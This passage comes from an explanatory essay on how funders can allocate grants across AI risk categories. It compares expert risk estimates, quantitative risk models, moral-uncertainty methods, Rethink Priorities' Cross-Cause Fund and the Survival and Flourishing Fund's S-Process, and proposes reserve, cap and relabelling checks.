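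They did this for two scenarios. In "business as usual", governments and organisations add no new measures aimed at AI risks. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce those risks. The table gives rounded averages for five risks.

| Risk | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations | Fall in percentage points | Fall as a share of the risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 22% | 12% | 10 | about 45% |
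| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% | 9 | about 43% |
| Power centralisation | 18% | 11% | 7 | about 39% |
| Competitive dynamics | 17% | 7% | 10 | about 59% |
| Misalignment | 17% | 9% | 8 | about 47% |

The risks that fall the most aren't necessarily the best places to spend money. Dangerous capabilities tie with competitive dynamics for the largest fall in percentage points, but they are well behind when the fall is measured as a share of the original risk. The study gives three possible reasons for a large fall: the risk may be easier to reduce, people may already be working on it, or it may have started higher and had more room to fall. The study's design can't separate these explanations.

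The scenarios also don't specify any project or its cost. The researchers deliberately kept the description of pragmatic mitigations short, and they acknowledge that experts may have imagined different policies. They didn't ask which measures would work. The results therefore compare risk categories, and a funder who used these results to rank projects would give every misalignment project the same score.

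The probabilities are uncertain. The experts were specialists in AI risks without proven forecasting records, and each rated only the risks they knew about, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters. Under business as usual, the 95% confidence interval is 12% to 25% for power centralisation and 17% to 26% for dangerous capabilities. Forecasting tournaments have produced estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030, though for much worse catastrophes, such as 800 million deaths.

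The categories overlap too. An AI system that helped someone make a biological weapon could count under both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks", so a funder can't add up the 24 probabilities to get the total risk. The weapons and cyberattacks category also includes both national weapons programmes and individuals misusing ordinary AI tools, and one project is unlikely to stop both.

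A more detailed approach is to break each danger into steps. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, propose six stages:

1. Choose representative scenarios, each with a type of attacker, target and method.
2. Split each scenario into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that each step succeeds, and the damage from a successful attack.
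3. Estimate these quantities for attackers who make little or no use of AI.
4. Choose indicators of what an AI model can do, such as its scores on standard tests.
5. Ask experts how each quantity would change if attackers had a model with given scores.
6. Combine the estimates by running many simulations, which give a range of possible outcomes instead of one number.

This structure is mainly meant to measure how much an AI model adds to a risk, but a funder could also use it to measure how much a grant removes. Suppose ten groups each attempt two attacks a year, 5% of attempts succeed, and each success does $1bn of damage. The expected damage is 10 × 2 × 0.05 × $1bn = $1bn a year. If a security project cuts the success rate to 4%, expected damage falls by $200m a year. People who disagree about the project can at least see which of the four numbers they disagree about.

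Murray and colleagues tested part of the process by giving a cybersecurity expert 12 probabilities and the reasons for them. They had falsified three of the probabilities, along with their reasons, and the expert objected to all three. This is encouraging, but the test involved one person, and spotting a planted error is easier than knowing that the other nine figures are right. There is still little data on harm caused by AI to check the results against.

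Dividing a scenario into more steps makes each step easier to estimate and shows where a defence would help most. But Murray and colleagues warn that a detailed model can miss routes that an expert would have allowed for in a single overall judgement, and that experts may imagine different mechanisms for the same step. The probabilities also shift with the list of scenarios, as noted earlier. The researchers have tested the method mostly on cyberattacks and don't claim that it works for diffuse risks that build up over time, which probably include a gradual concentration of power.

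Multiplying estimates also multiplies their errors. If each of the four numbers is typically wrong by a factor of two, and the errors are independent, their product is typically wrong by a factor of four. Suppose the true values of projects typically differ by a factor of two. Applying the shrinkage formula to the logarithms of the values gives a weight of 1 / (1 + 4) = 0.2, so a project that appears 16 times as good as the average is probably only about 1.7 times as good. A funder could still use such estimates to reject projects that look hopeless, but could rarely use them to choose confidently between two promising ones.

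### Doubts about the philosophical premises

A ranking may also depend on questions that more data can't settle, such as how bad tyranny is, how much future people count, and what to do when moral theories disagree. Marcus Davis (2025) argues in *We Should Be More Uncertain About Cause Prioritization Based on Philosophical Arguments* that the evidence on such questions is too weak to support much confidence that any one intervention is best.

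Davis, who runs the research organisation Rethink Priorities, compares philosophy with an imaginary scientific field in which experts have defended ten rival theories for decades. The experts disagree about methods and are unlikely to find decisive evidence. An outsider shouldn't be more than 50% confident in any one theory, and about 10% would be more reasonable. Davis thinks many questions about which causes deserve money are similarly unsettled, and that donors who would distrust a single medical or economic trial should distrust a philosophical argument even more.

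The method for combining moral theories mattered a great deal. Davis assigned credences to several theories and used Rethink Priorities' software to divide an imaginary budget among global health, animal welfare and the prevention of global catastrophes. With the same moral and factual beliefs, each of the three areas received at least 75% of the money under at least one method.

Adding a tenth project to a list of nine also substantially changed the allocation under the *Borda method*, in which projects earn points according to their position in each theory's ranking. To see why, suppose a funder has 60% credence in the survival view, which ranks alignment research above audits, and 40% in the liberty view, which ranks audits higher. If first place earns one point and second place none, alignment research wins by 0.6 to 0.4.

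Now a second, slightly worse auditing team applies. The survival view ranks alignment research first, the original audits second and the new team third. The liberty view ranks the original audits first, the new team second and alignment research third. With two points for first place and one for second, alignment research scores 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 and the original audits score 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 2 = 1.4, so adding the worse team has moved the original audits into first place.

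Averaging across theories has a different weakness. As the example of the missionaries illustrated, an unlikely theory can dominate the average if its stakes are enormous. Davis adds that the unlikely theory may be a variant of a more plausible one. If a funder has 10% credence in a moral theory and 0.1% in a variant on which everything matters 100,000 times as much, the variant has 1,000 times as much influence as the original.

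Davis takes all this as a reason to diversify, but doesn't develop the case in detail. Weak evidence alone doesn't determine how to divide the money, since splitting it equally or in proportion to credence also rests on philosophical premises. Davis also accepts that funders can often tell which of two charities with the same goal is more efficient. Funders don't need to decide how bad tyranny is to compare two projects that make theft of model weights less likely, provided both protect against the same thieves. The doubts matter more when funders choose between audits and alignment research, because changing the weight on tyranny from 0.5 to 1 reverses the ranking.

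## How can funders keep a ranking open to checking, and can they combine it with budgets?

Donors and applicants will want to check a ranking based on estimates this uncertain before they trust it. Anyone can check a category budget by adding up its grants, but checking a ranking requires seeing the scenarios, probabilities and harm weights behind it and having some way to judge whether they are sensible.

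### What category budgets make easier

If a foundation promises to spend a third of its money on misuse, outsiders can check by adding up the misuse grants, but the total depends on which grants someone decides to count. In the running example, the ranking gives $30m each to security and audits. The funder could report $20m of the security money as misuse spending, $20m of the audit money as spending on power concentration, and the remaining $10m of each as misalignment spending. Each label would be defensible, since security and audits both reduce misalignment risk. The funder would then have kept a promise to spend a third on each risk without changing any grants.

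Category budgets also suit specialists. Someone who has worked on DNA synthesis for ten years can compare two screening proposals using the same evidence and measures of success. Few people know enough to compare a screening proposal with a new way of auditing AI models. A funder who ranks all projects together still needs specialists, but must get them to score their projects on a common scale.

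Budgets also give grantees steadier income. Under the ranking, a funder who came to think lasting tyranny was only half as bad as other catastrophes would stop funding audits, which could force every auditing team it supports to close.

A budget can also reveal that an area has no projects, which is easy to miss when ranking existing ones. For example, a manager with $20m for power concentration and no applications has a reason to look for people who could start projects. However, a funder could get most of this benefit by using the categories as a checklist when searching for projects, without reserving money for them.

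### Is an explicit model easier to check?

Rethink Priorities, which published a model for comparing causes in May 2026, argues that outsiders can't check informal allocations. Without a model, a person dividing money among causes has to apply moral weights, attitudes to risk and factual estimates consistently to every option, all in their head. Rethink Priorities thinks this is impossible in practice, and that even the person who made the allocation can't see how they reached it. Marcus Davis, in *Introducing Rethink Priorities’ Cross-Cause Prioritization Series*, adds that people who ignore these questions still answer them implicitly.

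The size of a budget seems easy to check, because the list of grants shows whether a funder spent a third of its money on misuse. But the list doesn't show why the share was a third. With a model, a critic can change an input and see how the result changes.

In the comments on the model's launch, a reader found a weak input within days and learned that it mattered less than it seemed to. At the time, the model cut the estimated value of all work outside AI safety by 40%, to allow for the chance that AI would make the work pointless. The reader asked where the 40% came from. Rethink Priorities replied that it was an approximation, chosen after informal conversations with several people who work on AI and on comparing causes, and that raising it to 90% would make little difference to the share for animal welfare.

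Another reader worried about the researchers instead of the numbers. This reader thought that half the team had previously advocated for animal welfare and that none had a special interest in global health, which could matter in a project with perhaps hundreds of subjective decisions. Rethink Priorities disputed the description of its team and asked the reader to name a specific input that was wrong. The request is fair, but few donors have time to examine hundreds of inputs. Most will have to judge the people who chose them, much as they would judge the manager of a category budget.

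Rethink Priorities estimates that only 2% of the effort that effective altruists put into setting priorities in 2025 went to comparing projects across causes. It based this estimate on the number of full-time-equivalent research and grantmaking staff at ten organisations.

| Type of work | Full-time equivalents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing projects within a cause | 198.1 | 89% |
| Comparing whole causes | 19.5 | 9% |
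| Comparing projects across causes | 3.95 | 2% |

The count is rough because the researchers estimated many of the figures from staff lists and guessed how people divided their time. They counted everyone at some organisations as working within a single cause. One academic institute accounts for 15.8 of the 19.5 people comparing causes, and Rethink Priorities itself accounts for 3.3 of the 3.95 comparing projects across causes, so it was measuring how scarce its own speciality is. The causes are also so broad that someone who compared alignment research with audits for hidden loyalties would probably count as working within one cause, because both projects concern AI. The figures therefore don't show how often funders of AI safety compare projects across misalignment, misuse and power concentration.

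A small share also doesn't prove that the work is neglected, because there are far more projects than causes, and a comparison across causes can reuse estimates that specialists have already made. Still, four people is very few for a movement whose main aim is to find the best ways of doing good.

### How the Cross-Cause Fund works

Rethink Priorities uses its model to run the Cross-Cause Fund, which pools donations and passes them on to eight other funds. Two work on global health, three on animal welfare and three on global catastrophic risks. The last three cover AI, biosecurity and nuclear weapons. As Rethink Priorities described it at the launch, the calculation has six steps:

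1. Researchers estimate what each fund achieves with additional money, in units that suit its work, such as years of human life saved or years of animal suffering avoided.
2. They draw a curve showing how quickly the fund's returns diminish, with help from fund managers and outside experts.
3. They put the estimates into a grid of six time periods by eight attitudes to risk. The periods run from the next five years to more than 500 years away. The attitudes run from taking the plain average of all outcomes to giving heavy extra weight to avoiding harm.
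4. They score every fund under 14 worldviews. Each worldview combines an attitude to risk with a set of moral weights, a discount for each time period and a view about how much AI will disrupt other work.
5. They divide an imaginary $200m among the funds in steps of $2m, lowering a fund's score each time it receives money. They do this separately for each of several methods of combining worldviews, including bargaining and maximising expected choiceworthiness.
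6. They average the resulting allocations, giving each method a weight that reflects their credence in it.

In Rethink Priorities' *How the Donor Compass model works*, a guide to the model with worked examples, the formula for one type of benefit is:

score = moral weight × sum over all periods of (benefit in that period × discount for that period)

For example, the estimates for GiveWell's fund include 11,706 years of life saved in the first five years, 910 in the next five, 325 in the ten after that and 65 in the following 80. Multiplied by discount factors of 1, 0.95, 0.85 and 0.7 and a moral weight of 1, they add about 12,900 to the fund's score.

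Attitude to risk can matter far more than any of those figures. The table shows the scores of five funds under a worldview that counts only humans and gives some weight to the distant future. In the last column, the researchers reduce the weight on the most optimistic outcomes, those above the 97.5th percentile, so that it falls to 1% at the 99th percentile and zero at the 99.9th.

| Fund | Score using the plain average | Score when sceptical of the best outcomes |
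|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 1.12 × 10³¹ | −5.18 × 10²⁹ |
| Nuclear weapons | 1.11 × 10³¹ | −5.21 × 10²⁹ |
| AI | 1.10 × 10³⁰ | −2.71 × 10³¹ |
| GiveWell | 20,024 | 19,796 |
| Lead exposure | 18,689 | 16,994 |

The first three scores are enormous because they include the value of all the future generations who would live if humanity avoided extinction. Most of that value comes from a few very good outcomes. If those outcomes are left out, the possible harms outweigh the benefits for these three, while GiveWell's score hardly changes.

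The allocation also depends on how the donor combines worldviews. Suppose a donor with $10m has 80% credence in the sceptical version of this worldview and 20% in the other. If the donor splits the money in proportion to credence, GiveWell gets $8m and biosecurity gets $2m. If the donor maximises expected choiceworthiness, biosecurity gets everything, because 20% of 10³¹ is far more than 80% of 20,000. The Cross-Cause Fund averages across methods so that no single one determines the result, which makes its allocation partly a ranking and partly a set of worldview budgets.

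Rethink Priorities has continued to revise the model. The model launched with nine methods of combining worldviews, but Rethink Priorities' later *Methodology* lists six and replaces the discount for all work outside AI safety with a separate multiplier for each fund.

According to a reader who commented on the launch, 46% of the money was to go to animal welfare. Webster reports in *Cross-Cause Fund* that the first distribution came to more than $700,000 and followed the recommended split. A split calculated for $200m may be wrong for a sum this small. In one of the worked examples, biosecurity receives all of the first $10m, and the nuclear fund gets a share only when the budget is larger. Applying the $200m split to $700,000 makes sense if the fund expects to grow or treats its donations as part of a much larger total from many donors.

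### Which categories remain?

Rethink Priorities wants to move away from dividing money by cause first, but its model still relies on several divisions of this kind. For example, it set out to include at least one fund from each major cause area. This rule guarantees that every area is considered but doesn't guarantee it any money, so it affects the result much less than a category budget would. The rule could still exclude a better fund that belonged to no area.

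It matters more that the model compares funds rather than individual projects. The managers of the AI fund choose among AI projects and those of the biosecurity fund among biosecurity projects, so the model never compares a particular audit with a particular screening scheme. Rethink Priorities says it doesn't yet have the capacity to assess many individual projects, and that the funds already do this well. That is reasonable, but the donor's money within each fund is still a category budget.

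The launch version also measured each fund only by the results typical of its own area. Global health funds got credit for longer lives, less disability and higher incomes, and catastrophic-risk funds for years of life saved by preventing catastrophes. If a project to prevent pandemics also reduced ordinary disease, that benefit was not counted. The manager of a misalignment budget similarly leaves out a project's effect on misuse.

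For a funder concerned with AI, the most important division is how extinction risk is split among AI, biology and nuclear weapons. Rethink Priorities acknowledges that small changes in these shares can shift a large part of the allocation, and on its *Cross-Cause Fund* home page it warns donors to have less confidence in the split among these three funds than in the others. Someone has to decide whether a pandemic that terrorists design with the help of AI belongs to AI or to biology, and that decision affects both funds' scores without changing the danger.

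The 40% discount had a similar flaw. It applied to every fund except the AI fund, so anyone who raised it to reflect greater danger from AI also lowered the scores for biosecurity and nuclear weapons. Rethink Priorities found that raising it to 90% increased AI funding only slightly and reduced total funding for catastrophic risks. It agreed that biosecurity might deserve a different discount, since some of the worst outcomes from AI involve engineered diseases. The later change to separate multipliers makes this possible.

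### Funders that reserve part of the money

The Survival and Flourishing Fund organises grants funded by Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. It combines rankings with reserved budgets and publishes the size of each budget in advance.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund calls its method the *S-Process*, where the S stands for "simulation" (*SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*, 2024). Its *SFF-2021-H2 S-process recommendations announcement* describes how the method works. Each evaluator gives every application a marginal value function, which shows how valuable the next dollar would be after the applicant has received a given amount. The evaluators discuss the applications and adjust their functions. The funder states a similar function for each evaluator, showing the value of letting that person allocate more of the money. A computer then simulates what would happen under different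 ways of delegating the decisions.

Suppose an evaluator values the first $1m for audits at 10 points, the second at 6, and the first $1m for screening at 7. With $2m to allocate, the evaluator gives $1m to each. If a colleague has already given audits their first $1m, this evaluator's first $1m goes to screening instead. The method handles diminishing returns and other people's grants much as a ranking by marginal value should. It doesn't require a majority, so a project can get money because one evaluator rates it very highly. Evaluators also don't have to explain their points in terms of probabilities and harms, which makes the points easier to produce but harder for an outsider to check.

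For 2026, the Survival and Flourishing Fund expected to distribute $20m to $40m as follows:

| Part of the programme | Budget | Evaluators |
|---|---|---|
| Main track | $10m–20m | 6 |
| Freedom track | $2m–4m | 3 |
| Fairness track | $2m–4m | 3 |
| Climate change round | $2m–4m | specialists in the theme |
| Animal welfare round | $2m–4m | specialists in the theme |
| Human self-enhancement and empowerment round | $2m–4m | specialists in the theme |

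Half of the money is therefore in reserved budgets. All five budgets are the same size, as one would expect from the experiments on partition dependence, although equal sums are also convenient.

The freedom and fairness tracks resemble worldview budgets. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *S-Process Tracks* (2026) explains that some values which would benefit everyone have become associated with the political left or right, so a group seeking consensus may neglect them. The fund therefore gives each of these values its own evaluators, who believe in it strongly. But the fund also asks freedom-track applicants how to avoid concentrations of authority, so that track is partly a budget for reducing the risk of power concentration.

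The Survival and Flourishing Fund's three themed rounds are closer to category budgets. The fund created them to support work that earlier rounds may not have funded, and helping funders notice such gaps is the advantage of category budgets.

Labels matter less in the tracks than in the themed rounds. Applicants can flag their project for the freedom or fairness track, but evaluators in all three tracks can consider every eligible application. In a themed round, only that round's evaluators see an application. An organisation that wants to apply to several rounds must submit a different project to each, with its own team, plan and budget. An AI tool for monitoring the health of farm animals might fit both the main round and the animal welfare round, and its chances could depend on which one the applicant chose. The rules reduce this problem a little by letting screeners move an application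 to a themed round where they think it has a better chance.

Outsiders can check some of this. They can compare the grants with the announced budgets, and they know who many of the evaluators are. Six of the 12 evaluators in 2024 agreed to be named publicly, and nine of 12 did in 2025, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*.

*The commons without the tragedy* describes Lightcone Commons, a newer platform whose organisers helped to develop the S-Process software. They promise funders access to all applications and almost all evaluations before they commit any money. Funders can simulate where their money would go if they relied on a particular evaluator, and can leave if they dislike the result. They can also read records of the evaluators' debates. Evaluators earn 2% of the money that funders entrust to them. Over time this should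 favour accurate evaluators, but it may favour persuasive ones in work on AI catastrophes, where results are hard to observe.

Coefficient Giving, the foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy, also divides its work among funds with their own remits. Its *Request for Proposals* (2026) invites applications from people who want to start or expand funds for neglected problems in global health and wellbeing. The foundation expects to make at least ten early grants of $200,000 to $10m and at least three larger ones of $10m to $50m or more. It chooses the category before the projects because part of its aim is to create organisations that can spend money well when new donors arrive, and a ranking of existing projects would not have included them. The foundation describes its increased giving in this area as a temporary surge, so grantees know not to count on it as permanent income.

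### Reserving a little and ranking the rest

A funder could do something similar by reserving a small sum for each category, spending it on the project that does most for that category, and then ranking all the projects to allocate the rest of the budget. The table shows the results of this *mixed rule* for the running example, with $10m reserved for each category and constant returns.

| Carving | Alignment research | Screening | Audits | Security | Basis points removed | With equal category budgets |
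|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misalignment, misuse, power concentration | $10m | $10m | $10m | $30m | 117 | 102 |
| Misuse and power concentration merged | $10m | $0 | $20m | $30m | 121 | 111 |
| Misuse split into biological and cyber | $10m | $10m | $10m | $30m | 117 | 109.5 |
| Misalignment split into sudden and gradual | $20m | $10m | $10m | $20m | 110 | 99 |

The ranking alone removes 126 basis points however the funder divides the risks. The mixed rule removes 5 to 9 fewer in the first three rows and 16 fewer in the last, because splitting misalignment doubles the amount reserved for it. In all four rows, the mixed rule removes more than equal category budgets do.

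The funder can avoid this by fixing the overall reserve instead of the reserve for each category. If the two kinds of misalignment share one $10m reserve, the total returns to 117. If biological and cyber misuse share $10m in proportion to their probabilities, two to one, the total is 118.3. The range across the four ways of dividing the risks then narrows from 110–121 to 117–121.

The mixed rule gives up some expected risk reduction to protect the funder against errors in the estimates. With the three original categories, it moves $20m from audits to alignment research and screening. Based on the estimates, the funder gives up 2 × 20 = 40 basis points of risk reduction and gains 15 + 16 = 31, a net loss of 9. The funder would come out ahead if audits really remove less than 15.5 basis points per $10m instead of the estimated 20, and an error of that size is entirely possible.

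But the rule doesn't protect a funder that has overestimated the value of security, which still receives $30m. A funder worried about its top-ranked project could instead cap each project at $20m.

| Basis points removed | If the estimates are right | If security achieves nothing | If audits achieve nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking alone | 126 | 60 | 66 |
| $10m reserved for each of three categories | 117 | 51 | 97 |
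| At most $20m for each project | 116 | 72 | 76 |

The maximum costs about as much as the reserves and protects against both failures. It works however the funder divides the risks, but it depends on what counts as one project, because a team that wanted more than $20m could submit its work as two.

Either kind of insurance lowers the expected result if the estimates are unbiased. If the funder only thinks that the estimate for audits is noisier than the others, it should shrink that estimate before ranking. The reserves make more sense as protection against errors that the funder can't identify well enough to correct, and as a way to pay for things the scores leave out, such as keeping a team of specialists together.

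Category budgets make grantees' income steadier. With $10m reserved for each of the three original categories, the allocation is the same whether lasting tyranny is counted as 0.3 or 1.4 times as bad as other catastrophes. With the ranking alone, audits gain or lose $30m when that multiplier crosses two thirds.

Small reserves also give up less risk reduction than large ones. Reserving the first $10m for each of the three categories loses 9 basis points. Reserving a second $10m for each loses another 15, because it takes the money away from security, the best project, and leaves the funder with equal category budgets.

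With the diminishing returns of the earlier examples, the premium can disappear, because the ranking already gives every project at least $10m. The mixed rule then produces the same allocation as the ranking in the first three rows of the table, and gives up about 4 basis points in the last. By setting a reserve, the funder can therefore promise alignment researchers at least $10m in advance and lose little, because it expected to give them that much anyway.

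### A relabelling check

Under any allocation rule, a funder can test how much the category labels affect the result. It writes down several ways of dividing the risks into categories, works out the allocation under each one using the same projects and estimates, and checks whether any project's funding changes.

Funders can summarize how much of an allocation is independent of the labels by adding up the least each project receives under any carving. With equal category budgets, alignment research always gets at least $15m, but each of the other three projects gets nothing under at least one carving, so only $15m of the $60m is independent of the labels. With $10m reserved for each category, the total is $40m, made up of at least $10m for alignment research, $10m for audits and $20m for security. It is $50m with a fixed total reserve of $30m, and the full $60m with the ranking alone.

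The $10m that still moves under the fixed reserve goes to screening when misuse is a category of its own and to audits when the funder merges misuse with power concentration. The funder should therefore ask whether it has a good reason to guarantee some money for stopping biological attacks, such as doubts about its estimate for audits or a promise to its donors. If it does, it should write that reason down and keep the reserve. If the only reason is that misuse was on the list it inherited, it should follow the ranking.

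For a pure ranking, the same test checks the calculations. The allocation shouldn't change, so any change means someone has made a mistake, such as using one average harm for a broad category. Testing whether the list of scenarios has influenced the probabilities still requires fresh estimates from separate groups. That takes more work and is most worthwhile when two projects are competing for a large grant.

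A funder can bias the check through its choice of which ways of dividing risks into categories to test. It would learn little if it tried only divisions it expected to agree, but trying enough strange ones could make almost any category budget look arbitrary. The funder should choose the divisions before seeing the results and include some proposed by people who disagree with the allocation. Publishing the results would also give outsiders something much shorter than the full model to examine.

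The same check would also work for the Cross-Cause Fund. Its researchers could move AI-designed pandemics from biology to AI, adjust both funds' estimates to match, and see how much money shifted as a result. Rethink Priorities is already working on a fuller analysis of how changes in its inputs affect its recommendations.
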